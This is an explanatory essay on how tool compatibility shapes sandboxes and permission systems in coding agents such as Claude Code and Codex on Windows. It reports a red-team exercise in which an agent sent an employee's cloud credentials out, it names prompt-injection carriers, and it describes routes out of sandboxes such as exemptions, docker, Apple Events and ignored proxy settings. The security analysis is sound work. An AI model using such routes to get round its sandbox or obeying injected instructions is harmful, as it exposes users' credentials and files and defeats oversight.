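# How compatibility with existing tools delays safer sandboxes and permission systems for AI agents

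## Why a restricted runtime breaks existing tools

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop, such as running shell commands or editing files. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are two widely used agents for programmers, and both can work directly on the developer's computer and files. The agent runtime is the software around the model that starts the tools, passes their results back to the model and controls what the tools may access.

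An AI agent on a software project uses git for version control, along with package managers, compilers, test runners and database clients. Most of these tools are older than the agents. Programmers wrote them for people who would start them by hand, with access to the whole user account, so a runtime that blocks part of that access makes some of them fail. Vendors therefore work under a compatibility constraint, a requirement that existing tools, plugins or workflows keep working, which limits what a new runtime can forbid. (A plugin is third-party code that adds functions to a host program; browsers and agents use several names for it.) Safer runtimes have often arrived late, with exceptions, or switched off by default. Compatibility is an obvious possible cause, but missing operating-system features or engineering cost could produce the same delay, so how much compatibility contributed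 has to be assessed case by case.

### One request, from the model down to the test program

When a developer types "run the tests and fix the failure", the runtime sends the model a prompt containing that sentence, general instructions, the name of the current folder and a description of every available tool. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists the tools for Codex as a shell tool that runs commands, a planning tool, web search, and any tools the user has added, usually through MCP servers. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, running on the user's machine (local) or elsewhere (remote).

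The model only returns text, which is either a final answer or a request for a tool call. Here it requests to run `npm test` in the project folder. The runtime starts a shell on the laptop, and the shell starts npm, the JavaScript package manager. npm starts the test runner, which starts a few worker processes, one of which opens a connection to a database. When they finish, the runtime appends their printed output to the prompt and queries the model again. The prompt now includes the error message, and the model requests the contents of the failing file, then an edit, then another test run. The turn ends when the model returns a message for the user instead of another tool call. Bolin says an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in one turn.

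The worker process in this chain has inherited access, meaning the full rights of the user's account, which a program receives by default when that user starts it. Nobody in the chain decided what the worker should be able to do. According to the Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)*, a new process gets copies of its parent's user and group IDs, its real user ID stays the same when it loads a different program, and the kernel (the core of the operating system) uses IDs of this kind to determine which files the process may open. Windows also gives a new process its parent's privileges by default, according to the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. So a worker several steps below the agent, whose job is to check a database query, can also read the developer's SSH keys and delete the family photographs.

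This was more tolerable when a person chose each command. An agent chooses commands partly based on text it has just read, much of it written by other people. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists repositories, pull requests, git histories and MCP responses among the places where an attacker can plant instructions. An attacker can also go through the user. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher persuaded an employee to launch Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine setup work. One step told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have prevented this, since the instruction came from the legitimate user.

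### Permission systems and sandboxes

Permission systems and sandboxes both narrow inherited access, but they work at different moments. A permission system is a set of rules, applied before or during an action, for whether a program may use a given resource. In coding agents, the rules mostly apply beforehand. The runtime compares the text of a command with its rules, then runs the command, refuses it or asks the user. A sandbox limits which files, networks and processes a program can reach, and the operating system or a virtual machine enforces that limit for as long as the program runs.

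When an agent runs `npm test`, a permission system checks only the text of the command. What the command does depends on a script in the project, which the agent may have rewritten a minute earlier, and a rule that allows the command also allows the rewritten script. NVIDIA makes the general point that once control passes to a subprocess, the application that checked the command can neither observe nor stop what happens next. The operating system can do both. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code says that the sandbox boundary holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests". But a sandbox that permits writes inside the project folder can't distinguish a good edit there from a ruinous one.

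Runtimes therefore use both sandboxes and approval prompts. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that in Codex, the sandbox sets the technical limits and a separate approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask before crossing them. Relying on prompts alone wears users out. In Anthropic's usage data, users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts and gave each one less attention as the number grew. The company reports 84% fewer prompts after it added a sandbox to Claude Code. These are the vendor's own figures, but they give vendors a clear reason to want sandboxes that work.

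The boundary can also enclose more than a single command. A container gives a group of programs their own view of files, processes and network while they share the host's kernel. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer with its own kernel, and Anthropic ranks a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation. Some projects put an entire existing agent inside a container or virtual machine. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that they do so because retrofitting security into an agent is difficult and error-prone, and an agent's usefulness depends on how many features it supports.

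### Dependencies that only show up under restriction

A child process inherits its parent's restrictions just as it inherits its access. Wiesen, one of the OpenAI engineers who worked on the Codex sandbox for Windows, stresses in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that every descendant of a sandboxed command stays inside the same boundary. This is essential for security, but it means the boundary has to suit the test runner, its workers, and any helper program that a library starts without the developer's knowledge.

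Once a user turns on Claude Code's sandbox, commands can by default write to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folder the user has added. They cannot reach the network directly and must go through a proxy, a relay outside the sandbox that checks each host name against an allowlist (a list of the only files, hosts or commands that a program may use). A test suite that only computes things runs as before, but other programs fail because they depend on something that inherited access always supplied, so nobody had reason to document it.

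Some tools write outside the project folder. Anthropic says `kubectl`, `terraform` and `npm` may need to. This is the mildest incompatibility, since the user can allow writes to one more folder and keep every other restriction.

Network connections cause more trouble. The sandbox specifies its proxy through environment variables, which not all programs use. `curl`, npm, and git over HTTPS do, but plain `ssh` and most database drivers open their own connections and therefore can't get out, even to a host on the allowlist. The error message is usually something like "Could not resolve host", which leads developers to look for a fault in the network. Wiesen encountered the opposite problem with such programs in an early Windows prototype of the Codex sandbox. The prototype relied on these variables to block traffic, with no firewall behind them, so even well-meaning programs that ignored the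 variables would have bypassed the block.

Other tools hand their work to a background service. The `docker` command, which manages containers, passes its instructions to a service that already runs outside the sandbox. Docker fails if the sandbox blocks access to that service, but allowing access lets a sandboxed command use the service to do nearly anything on the host. The test runner `jest` can hang or fail when it uses watchman, a file-watching service that doesn't work with the sandbox. On Linux, each sandboxed command also has a private version of localhost, the address by which a computer reaches itself, so a test can't directly reach a database that the developer started in another window.

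Tools that start another application have the same problem as docker. On macOS, `open` and browser-based logins rely on Apple Events, which are messages that one program uses to control another. The sandbox blocks these messages by default. A user can allow them, but sandboxed commands can then launch other applications outside the sandbox without a prompt.

Giving a tool access to an extra folder or host is a small concession. With docker and Apple Events, the access a tool needs is also a way out of the sandbox, and the sandbox can't grant a narrower permission at the level where it works. A count of broken tools doesn't show this difference, and I expect the second group to hold vendors back for longer than its size suggests.

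### How small failure rates add up

A sandbox that works with nearly every tool can still interrupt many tasks, because a task needs all of its tools to work. If a task uses 20 tools and each has an independent 98% chance of working in the sandbox, the chance that the task finishes without an exception is $0.98^{20}$, or about 67%. At 99.5% per tool, the chance rises to about 90%. For 99% of tasks to finish without an exception, each tool would need about a 99.95% chance of working.

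These numbers are illustrative, not measured, and they assume that failures are independent, which isn't true in real projects. Database drivers, for example, all fail for the same reason. A project built around docker runs into an exception on almost every task, while a small library may never hit one. If the average stays at 98%, this clustering raises the overall share of tasks that finish without an exception, but it concentrates the exceptions on particular developers. A command that worked once in the sandbox will also usually work again, so hundreds of tool calls don't carry hundreds of separate risks.

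### Five responses open to a vendor

The vendor can keep the sandbox boundary intact and let the tool break, which leaves users to adapt. Claude Code does this with jest and watchman, and Anthropic advises users to run jest with watchman turned off.

An exemption lets a named tool or command run outside the sandbox because it fails inside. Claude Code has a setting for this, and Codex has rules that match the beginning of a command. An exempt command regains all of its inherited access. Anthropic warns about `docker compose` because it takes its instructions from a project file, which the agent can write and then run outside the sandbox. Whole categories of program can also run outside the sandbox from the start, as local MCP servers do in both Claude Code and Codex.

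A third option is to loosen the restriction for every program. When a Claude Code user allows writes to a folder because `kubectl` needs it, every other sandboxed command can write there too. By default, Claude Code's sandbox also lets commands read almost the entire disk, including credential files, unless the user blocks access. This keeps programs from breaking because they can't read a file, but it also exposes keys to theft.

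A compatibility layer, which is code that lets an old program run unchanged under new restrictions, takes more work. Claude Code uses one to carry git's SSH connections through its proxy. On Linux this works once the user has allowed the host. On macOS git over SSH still fails because the tunnel can't authenticate to the proxy, so users must either switch to HTTPS or exempt git's network commands. The vendor has to build and maintain such a layer for each kind of dependency and sometimes for each operating system.

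Finally, the vendor can postpone the sandbox or make it optional. Codex applies its sandbox in the default mode and offers full access as an alternative, while Claude Code leaves its shell sandbox off by default. Much also depends on whether the runtime stops, asks the user, or runs without the sandbox when the sandbox cannot start or a command fails in it. In Claude Code, the model may request a retry outside the sandbox after a command fails, and the user's permission settings determine whether anyone has to approve it. If the sandbox can't start at all, such as when a Linux machine lacks a required package, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. Administrators can change a setting to make the program refuse to start instead.

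## Claude Code's shell sandbox and the tools that fail in it

Claude Code launched without a sandbox. It read files freely but asked the user before every write, shell command or network connection, and Anthropic says that approval fatigue appeared within weeks. The shell sandbox followed in October 2025 as a research preview. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) presents it as a way to set limits in advance so that commands can run within them without a prompt each time. The sandbox was therefore meant to offer convenience as well as safety. When a tool fails inside it, the developer loses that convenience and gets an error instead of a prompt.

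### How a command runs inside the sandbox

Claude Code itself runs outside the sandbox, with the user's full rights. When the model requests a shell command, Claude Code turns the user's settings into restrictions and starts the shell under them.

On macOS, the sandbox uses Seatbelt, a framework built into the operating system, so users don't have to install anything. On Linux, it uses bubblewrap, a small program that gives a command its own view of the file system, and socat, which relays network traffic. WSL2, the Linux environment inside Windows, works the same way. Linux users have to install both packages. On Ubuntu 24.04 and later, the default security policy stops bubblewrap from setting up its isolation, so Anthropic tells users to add a profile that permits it. These obstacles don't affect Mac users and aren't caused by old developer tools.

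The sandbox keeps some files read-only, including shell startup files, git's hooks and Claude Code's own settings, even in directories that a command may write to, because a command that changed them could give itself more access later. `git merge` and `git checkout` therefore fail with "unable to unlink old" when they need to replace one of these files. Users can't exempt individual files from this restriction.

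On Linux, the sandbox runs the command in a private network namespace with no connection to the outside. On macOS, Seatbelt by default blocks every connection except the one to Claude Code's proxy. The proxy's allowlist starts empty. When a command tries to contact a new host, it waits while Claude Code asks the user, who can allow the host for the session or permanently. The proxy decides by host name and by default doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so permission for a host covers whatever the command sends there.

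The sandbox applies only to shell commands. Claude's built-in file and web tools follow permission rules instead, and local MCP servers run with full access. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, a guide for people who handle the university's data, says the most common mistake is believing that the sandbox restricts everything.

### Documented failures and the price of each fix

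In November 2025, Anthropic's sandbox documentation had one sentence on compatibility, which warned that some tools might need different settings or have to run outside the sandbox. By October 2026, it had a troubleshooting section with more than a dozen entries. The table shows the problems developers are most likely to run into.

| Tool | Why it fails | Documented fix | What the fix costs |
|---|---|---|---|
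| `docker` | It needs a background service outside the sandbox | Exempt the docker commands the project needs | Those commands run with the user's full access |
| `jest` with watchman | The watchman file-watching service doesn't work with the sandbox | Run `jest --no-watchman` | Nothing; the boundary stays whole |
| Go-based tools on macOS, such as `gh`, `gcloud` and `terraform` | They can't verify a server's certificate under Seatbelt | Exempt each tool | The tool runs with full access and its stored credentials |
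| Database clients | They ignore the proxy settings and have no other route to the network | Exempt the script that needs the database, with a prompt for each run | The script runs with full access |
| Clients of a server on localhost | The sandbox blocks direct connections to servers outside it | On macOS, open localhost with a setting; on Linux, exempt the command | On macOS, every sandboxed command can reach every local service; on Linux, the command runs with full access |
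| `open`, `osascript` and browser logins on macOS | The sandbox blocks Apple Events | Allow Apple Events, or exempt the command | Allowing them lets sandboxed commands start other applications outside the boundary |

Only the watchman fix leaves the sandbox's restrictions unchanged. Most of the others exempt the tool from the sandbox, which lifts all of those restrictions even though only one made the tool fail.

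Apache Magpie's *Sandbox troubleshooting*, a catalogue for users of that open-source project's Claude Code setup, traces the Go tools' failure to the way Go programs check certificates on macOS. They hand the check to Apple's Security framework, which depends on system services that the Seatbelt profile doesn't expose. `gh`, GitHub's command-line client, reads its login token through the same framework, so it sometimes reports a missing login when the login is fine. The proxy itself works, since a Python program got a normal reply through it. Magpie found no setting that would expose only the missing services, so the remaining option is to exempt the tools from the sandbox.

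Even the exemption works only some of the time. Claude Code compares it with the text of the whole call, and every command in the call has to match. In Magpie's tests on macOS, a plain `gh` command ran outside the sandbox as intended. The same command stayed inside when it sent its output to a file or another program, and so did a command to create a pull request whose description contained a backtick, which marks code in GitHub's text format. Strict matching is justified because an exemption for `gh` would otherwise cover any command chained to it. But a developer who has applied the documented fix and still gets the certificate error will find it hard to guess why.

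Magpie's developers rejected the fix that Anthropic recommends for Docker, because access to the Docker service brings access to the host. They instead wrote a gateway that runs outside the sandbox, holds the only connection to the Docker service and checks each request against a policy. For example, it refuses requests to mount a folder that isn't on an approved list. The gateway is a compatibility layer that can grant narrower permissions than the sandbox, because it can interpret individual Docker requests, while the sandbox controls only the channel that carries them.

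It restores only some of Docker's functions, though. Builds with BuildKit, Docker's newer build system, fail because the gateway can't inspect their traffic. Tools that pass the Docker connection into a container also fail. Apache Airflow, a large project for scheduling data jobs, has a development tool called `breeze` that has both problems. Magpie's advice is to let the user run it from an ordinary terminal.

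Magpie's setup is also stricter than Claude Code's defaults because it blocks reads of most of the home directory, which caused several of its documented failures. Sandboxed commands could no longer find `uv`, a Python package manager, or read the public key that git needs to sign a commit. Git also couldn't access a shared folder of hooks, the scripts that check a commit before it goes through. Because git skips missing hooks without an error, commits went through unchecked until the project's test server caught the problems. These failures show how much ordinary work would break if Anthropic simply reversed Claude Code's default of leaving nearly the whole disk readable.

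### A database client, from the error to the exemption

Suppose a developer asks Claude why yesterday's orders are missing from a report. Claude writes a query and runs `./scripts/orders.sh`, which connects to a PostgreSQL database at `db.example.com`, port 5432.

Claude Code starts the script in the sandbox and sets the environment variables that point to its proxy. The PostgreSQL client ignores these variables and tries to look up the host name through the operating system so that it can connect directly. On Linux, the sandbox's private network has no direct route out, and the client prints "Temporary failure in name resolution" or "Network is unreachable". On macOS, it prints "Operation not permitted" or "Could not resolve host".

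Even a developer who suspects the sandbox rather than the network will probably add `db.example.com` to the allowlist. This won't help, because only the proxy checks the allowlist, and the connection never reaches the proxy. When a program uses the proxy to reach a host that isn't allowed, the user gets a network prompt or the program gets a 403 refusal. A failed name lookup instead suggests that the program isn't using the proxy.

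Claude receives the same error and may ask to run the script again outside the sandbox. In manual mode, the developer sees a prompt titled "Bash command (unsandboxed)". In auto mode, a separate classifier model evaluates the command. If the developer has a rule that allows the script, it also covers the second run, and no prompt appears. Outside the sandbox, the query works, and for that run the script can read, change and send anything the developer can.

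For a script that runs often, Anthropic suggests exempting only that script from the sandbox and adding a rule that asks for approval each time it runs. The developer should review the script at every prompt, because it is in the project folder, where Claude can edit it.

The developer needed access to one host on one port. Claude Code's allowlist can specify both, but only the proxy can grant that access, and a database driver can't use the proxy. Anthropic recommends the exemption in this case, rather than a tunnel like the one for git over SSH.

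If the database runs on the developer's own machine, tests can often connect to it through a Unix socket, a channel between programs on the same computer that appears as a file. *Claude Code Sandbox*, a note from the software development firm makandra, describes how to configure a project so that tests inside the sandbox omit the host name and connect through the socket. This requires a setting that gives sandboxed commands access to all Unix sockets, including ones used by unrelated system services. makandra accepts the risk, reasoning that Claude otherwise couldn't run tests in the sandbox and would have to work outside it more often. Magpie notes that users can allow individual sockets on macOS but must allow all or none on Linux.

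### Defaults in October 2026

In October 2026 the sandbox was still off by default. Even when a user turned it on, commands could run without it if it couldn't start or if they failed inside it. Native Windows has no sandbox, so Claude Code runs commands there without one. Anthropic supplies a short test to check that commands run in the sandbox, which is sensible because if a missing package keeps the sandbox from starting, the commands run anyway.

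Little of this has changed in a year. In November 2025 Anthropic described Windows support as planned, and in October 2026 it still directed Windows users to WSL2. Its release notes from 30 October to 10 November 2026 list no change to the off-by-default setting. The changes have been to detailed controls. Since version 2.1.285, for instance, a project's settings file can no longer permit reruns outside the sandbox when the user's own settings forbid them. In auto mode, Claude now names the hosts a command needs, and approval gives access to those hosts for that command only.

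In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, a classifier reviews actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change by the weakness of manual approval, which the sandbox was also meant to solve. In an engineering post on auto mode, Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires network or host access breaks the isolation. This complaint about compatibility doesn't directly explain why the sandbox is off by default, but it suggests why Anthropic gave most users a classifier by default and left the sandbox optional.

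Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox*, the documentation for the data company's coding agent, describes a sandbox that, like Claude Code's, is off by default and lets the agent ask to run a failed command on the host. Its example list of exempt commands contains `docker` and `kubectl`. This is weak evidence that Snowflake chose these defaults independently, because many of its setting names are identical to Claude Code's and it may have copied the defaults along with the design. Snowflake also labels the feature experimental, which is a separate reason to leave it off by default.

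### What an organization can enforce

Administrators can deliver settings that override a developer's own. Anthropic's recommended configuration turns the sandbox on, prevents Claude Code from starting if the sandbox can't start, and disables rerunning commands outside the sandbox.

Under this policy, Claude Code can't start on a Linux laptop without bubblewrap until someone installs the package, and it can't start on native Windows at all. A company with a mixed fleet must therefore either exempt its Windows machines or move those developers to WSL2 or a container. Inside an unprivileged container, commands run through bubblewrap fail until the user turns on a weaker mode, which Anthropic recommends only where the outer container already provides the isolation.

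When Claude Code is configured not to rerun failed commands outside the sandbox, Docker commands, `gh` on a Mac and the database script all fail unless an exemption was set up in advance. Claude Code also ignores exemptions in a project's settings files under this configuration, so a team can't ship a working setup with its code. The administrator has to add the exemptions that approved tools need. Git operations that touch a protected file fail too, and the developer has to run them by hand.

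Another setting restricts network access to hosts on the administrator's list, and Claude Code blocks every other host without prompting the developer. A build that fetches a package from an unlisted registry fails until the administrator adds the host, even when the developer knows it is harmless.

The strict configuration stops the model and the project from choosing to run commands outside the sandbox, but developers still can. Anthropic says that exemptions in a developer's own settings continue to apply and that administrators have no setting to block them. Commands that developers type themselves at Claude Code's shell prompt also usually run outside the sandbox, with the same access they would have in any terminal. Whether the configuration provides enough protection therefore depends on how carefully developers decide what to run outside the sandbox.

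### What the 93% and 84% figures measure

Anthropic's case for the sandbox rests on the 93% approval rate and the 84% cut in prompts. According to the launch post, the 84% figure comes from internal usage at Anthropic. Anthropic's developers may well work on different projects from its customers and have more patience with Claude Code's settings.

A high approval rate is also ambiguous, because a careful reviewer would approve 93 of 100 commands if 93 were harmless. In August 2026 Anthropic put the rate at 97% and conceded that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. Its better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which a research vendor replaced one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't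 working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user, but the decline within sessions is hard to explain without fatigue.

The two headline numbers don't combine into a measure of safety. Take 100 prompts, of which the user would refuse 7, and let the sandbox remove 84. If the refusals are spread evenly, about 1 of them is among the 16 prompts that remain, and the other 6 commands now run without a question, inside the boundary. If all 7 are among the 16, the sandbox has removed only noise, and the user now refuses 44% of what is left. Anthropic's figures fit either case. (They also come from different groups of users, so the calculation is only an illustration.)

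Neither figure measures how many users turn the sandbox on, how often commands then run outside it, or how many incidents it has prevented. Anthropic has published a comparison of outcomes under auto mode and manual approval. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The same comparison between sandboxed and unsandboxed sessions would answer much of the question.

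There is little independent data on adoption. *SideKernel* (2026), a paper that proposes a virtual-machine sandbox for coding agents on macOS, includes a survey of 68 people who use such agents, 59 of whom use Claude Code. Of all 68 respondents, 26 (38%) were using a sandbox, 7 had stopped and 35 had never used one. The survey covers sandboxes of every kind, so it gives no adoption rate for Claude Code's. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points on the 38% figure.

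Of the 33 survey respondents who had ever used a sandbox, 8 complained about ports, localhost or networking, the same failures that Anthropic documents. Another 8 complained about having to set everything up from scratch, which is more typical of containers and virtual machines than of a shell sandbox that uses the developer's existing files. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties. But of those who had never used a sandbox, 60% had never considered it, and about a quarter thought the security benefit wasn't worth the effort. Broken tools can't have deterred the people who never considered a sandbox, and they kept the default.

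### Lenient fallbacks and optional boundaries

The best argument for letting failed commands run outside the sandbox is that developers would otherwise find it easier to turn the sandbox off. If one script in the project needs a database, letting that script run outside keeps every other command inside. makandra reasons the same way about Unix sockets. Claude Code's users do turn off protections that get in their way, and Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips permission prompts.

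As a rough comparison, if 5% of commands run outside a lenient sandbox and every user keeps it on, it covers 95% of commands. A strict sandbox covers every command from users who keep it on and none from those who turn it off, so it covers more commands overall only if more than 95% of users keep it on. A developer whose project is built around Docker seems unlikely to do so.

This comparison wrongly treats all commands as equally dangerous. The commands that run outside the sandbox are disproportionately ones that control containers, hold cloud credentials or reach production databases. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can get Claude Code to run something unsandboxed. The sandbox therefore protects less well against an attacker who is trying to use the fallback than against an agent's honest mistakes. For Claude Cowork, its agent for general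 office work, Anthropic originally chose a virtual machine with no such fallback.

An optional sandbox protects only the people who turn it on, and they are probably more careful than average already. The argument for a lenient fallback, if anything, supports having the sandbox on by default, because developers lose less from it when they can rerun failed commands outside it. OpenAI ships Codex with its sandbox on by default, although developers use it with many of the same tools. Compatibility therefore explains Claude Code's exemptions and reruns much better than it explains why the sandbox is off by default. On Linux, the extra packages and Ubuntu's security policy give Anthropic another reason to wait for the user to opt in. On a Mac there is nothing to install, so the remaining reasons are the work of configuring and supporting the sandbox and Anthropic's decision to rely on auto mode.

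## Codex on Windows and the missing operating-system sandbox

In September 2025, when Wiesen joined OpenAI's Codex team, Codex had a sandbox on macOS and Linux but not on Windows. Windows users could either approve nearly every command, even ones that only read files, or turn on full access and let the agent run anything without approval.

On macOS and Linux, Codex's default mode let commands read files almost anywhere, write only in the project folder and use the network only with the user's permission. Seatbelt and bubblewrap can impose rules like these on any program, even one not designed for them. Windows had no single tool that could do this, so OpenAI looked for one it could adapt.

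### Three Windows mechanisms that didn't fit

AppContainer is Windows' native sandbox for apps. An app's developer lists in advance what the app needs, such as internet access, and Windows refuses everything else. That suits a program with a narrow job, but Codex starts shells, git, Python, package managers, build tools and whatever else the model chooses, so nobody can list everything it needs in advance.

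Windows Sandbox is a small virtual machine that opens a fresh desktop and discards its contents when the user closes it. Pulapaka (2018) presented it in *Windows Sandbox* as a safe place to try a downloaded program. It runs far more software than AppContainer does, but the developer's project, tools and settings are all outside it. OpenAI would have had to set them up again inside the virtual machine and connect the virtual machine to the host system. Windows Home doesn't include Windows Sandbox either, so this approach would not have protected users of that edition.

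Windows gives each process and file an integrity level, a label for how far to trust it. A low-integrity process can't write to a medium-integrity file, even if the file's ordinary permissions would allow it, and most of a user's files are medium-integrity. OpenAI could have run commands at low integrity and relabelled the project folder as low, without administrator rights. But the label would have opened the folder to every low-integrity process on the machine, so another untrusted program that Windows had confined at that level could have altered the developer's source code. Wiesen considered this much riskier than giving one sandbox access to the folder.

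### Two checks on every write

OpenAI's first prototype combined lower-level parts of Windows. Windows identifies each user, group and login session by a security identifier, or SID. Every file and folder has an access control list that sets which SIDs may read, write or run it. Windows also lets a program create a synthetic SID, which belongs to no real user but can appear in these lists.

Codex created a synthetic SID called `sandbox-write` and gave it permission to write and delete in the project folder and any other folders the user had configured. It then denied that SID write access to the project's `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders.

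Next, Codex started each command with a write-restricted token. A token is the record Windows uses to determine whose rights a process has. This one carried the developer's identity and a second list of three SIDs: `sandbox-write`, the current login session, and Everyone, a built-in group that covers all users. Windows allows a process with such a token to write only if the developer and at least one SID on the second list both have permission. Reads require only the developer's permission, so commands could read whatever the developer could.

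Suppose a developer named Ana keeps a project in `C:\work\shop`, and Codex runs a script there that tries to write to four files.

| File | May Ana write to it? | May one of the three SIDs? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `C:\work\shop\src\cart.js` | Yes | Yes, `sandbox-write` | Windows allows the write |
| `C:\Users\Ana\Documents\taxes.xlsx` | Yes | No | Windows refuses |
| `C:\work\shop\.git\config` | Yes | No, Codex denied it | Windows refuses |
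| `C:\shared\notes.txt`, open to Everyone | Yes | Yes, Everyone | Windows allows the write |

The second check protects Ana's tax file. An ordinary process running as Ana could overwrite the file because she owns it, but the script gets an access error because the file's access list includes none of the three SIDs.

The rule for `.git` protects git's hooks, as Claude Code's sandbox does. It also blocks `git commit`, which has to write to `.git`, and creating a branch, which Wiesen mentions as an ordinary job for the agent. The agent needs approval to run those commands outside the sandbox.

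The sandbox can't protect a folder that the Everyone group can already write to, and OpenAI couldn't drop Everyone from the list if ordinary programs depend on shared system objects that they can access only through that group. *Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox* (Vaughan, 2026), a blog post on the later design, describes an audit that searches for such folders and warns the user. Codex leaves it to the user to change the permissions, which is reasonable because another program may rely on them.

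### A network block that programs could ignore

OpenAI wanted the prototype to work without administrator rights, which Windows generally requires for new firewall rules. It therefore tried to make common network tools fail by changing their environment. Codex set the proxy variables to a port on the local machine where nothing was listening. It replaced git's SSH command with one that exits with an error, and it put dummy `ssh` and `scp` scripts ahead of the real programs in the search path. A package download or a `git push` would then fail, and the developer could decide whether to approve it.

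These restrictions were only advisory, so programs that ignored the proxy variables could still connect, and a command could call the real `ssh` by its full path. Since the sandbox allowed reads almost everywhere, a malicious script could have collected Ana's credentials and sent them out without breaking any rule that Windows enforced.

A firewall rule would have stopped this, but Windows Firewall couldn't single out the sandboxed commands unless they ran under their own account. It can't match the extra SIDs in a restricted token. A rule for `codex.exe` wouldn't cover the programs that Codex starts, and a rule for `python.exe` would also cut off Ana's own Python scripts. A rule for Ana's account would block her browser. Blocking port 443, which most web traffic uses, would affect her other programs too and still leave the commands free to use other ports.

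### Separate accounts and a command runner

In the redesign, Codex creates two local Windows accounts. A firewall rule blocks all outbound traffic from `CodexSandboxOffline`. Commands with permission to use the network run under `CodexSandboxOnline`, which has no such rule. Because the rule applies to the whole account, it also stops programs that ignore proxy settings. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, a later release added filters from the Windows Filtering Platform, the lower-level system that the firewall depends on.

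Creating accounts and firewall rules requires administrator rights, so OpenAI gave up its goal of working without those rights. It calls the new design the elevated sandbox and the prototype the unelevated sandbox. A separate setup program requests administrator rights, creates the sandbox accounts, encrypts their passwords and stores the passwords where those accounts can't read them. Codex still runs with the developer's normal rights.

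Starting a command also became harder, because Codex runs as Ana and Windows wouldn't reliably let it start a process with a restricted token that belonged to another account. OpenAI got around this by adding a small program, the command runner, which Codex starts under a sandbox account. The runner makes a restricted copy of its own token and uses the copy to start the command. Everything the command starts inherits both the account and the restrictions.

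Windows still checks every write twice, but the first check now looks at the sandbox account's permissions instead of Ana's, so Codex has to give that account permission to write in the project as well.

### What ordinary tools and company laptops still cost

OpenAI's Codex guide, *Windows*, lists several ways sandbox setup can fail. The user may decline the administrator prompt, or company policy may forbid new local accounts, firewall changes or the type of login the sandbox accounts need. If policy blocks that login, setup can appear to succeed, but commands then fail with Windows error 1385.

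Codex can fall back to the unelevated sandbox when setup fails, which brings back the advisory network block. OpenAI recommends this as a temporary measure so that people can keep working. The developers most likely to need it are on managed company laptops, where the source code and credentials may be especially valuable. *Codex CLI Windows Sandbox Architecture* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that administrators can forbid the weaker mode. They then have to get the stronger setup past their own security policy. Developers can also run Codex in WSL2 with the Linux sandbox. This suits projects that already use Linux tools, but OpenAI warns that working on files in Windows folders can be slower from WSL2.

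By default, one Windows user can't read another's profile folder, so running commands under a new account would also have broken many that only needed to read a configuration file. The setup program therefore gave the sandbox accounts read access to the developer's profile and to the main Windows and program folders. Granting this access can take a long time, so Codex does it in the background.

The new permissions kept tools working inside the sandbox, but some of them broke programs unrelated to Codex. Gadget Hacks describes a GitHub issue from February 2026 in which users reported failures in SSH, in the Vivaldi browser's copy protection and in Cricut Design Space, a program for craft machines. They traced the failures to permissions that Codex had added under `C:\Users`. SSH probably failed because OpenSSH refuses to use a private key that other accounts can read.

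OpenAI has since narrowed this access. Codex 0.116.0 added support for restricting reads in the elevated sandbox, according to *Codex*, GitClear's summary of that release. Version 0.122.0 stopped granting permissions on the user's profile folder and filtered out paths that SSH's configuration depends on. Narrower access makes a sandboxed command more likely to fail because it can't read something it needs. The developer can then add the missing folder with a Codex command, but the permission lasts only for the session.

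Permissions on real files are also slow to change. On macOS, Codex can generate a new Seatbelt profile whenever the rules change, but on Windows it can require new permissions throughout a large project. These permissions can also go out of date. OpenAI says sandboxing may stop working after a user moves a project or changes the machine's permissions.

Both sandbox modes run commands on a private desktop, which keeps them away from the developer's windows. A graphical test program that relies on the normal desktop can fail there, so users can turn the private desktop off. The permission system also needed Windows-specific work, because Codex has to parse PowerShell, a shell language with its own syntax, to decide which commands can run without a prompt.

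### From the prototype to the March 2026 release

OpenAI started building the elevated sandbox into Codex before the Windows app came out. *Commit graph*, a mirror of OpenAI's change log for the code, records new Windows sandbox programs on 15 December 2025. It also shows that by 20 January 2026 an engineer was fixing the elevated setup on non-English versions of Windows, where built-in groups such as Administrators have different names.

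OpenAI's *Introducing the Codex app* confirms that the app reached Windows on 4 March 2026. Neowin's *OpenAI releases the much-awaited Codex app for Windows* (2026) reproduces the announcement, in which the company promised a "native agent sandbox". Gadget Hacks repeats a claim that Codex had no Windows sandbox before that launch, but the January fix contradicts this, as does the February complaint in the same article.

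The Mac app had come out a month earlier. Neowin attributes the longer wait on Windows to the difficulty of restricting file access and says OpenAI had been working with Microsoft on the problem. OpenAI had a commercial reason to solve it. Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases Codex App for Windows* quotes an OpenAI representative citing a 2025 survey in which nearly half of developers used Windows professionally.

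### Separating the two causes

Codex allows a better comparison than most cases of delay because, in September 2025, the vendor, the agent and many of the developer tools were the same on all three operating systems. OpenAI wanted those tools to keep working on every system, but only Windows users lacked a sandbox, so compatibility alone can't explain the difference.

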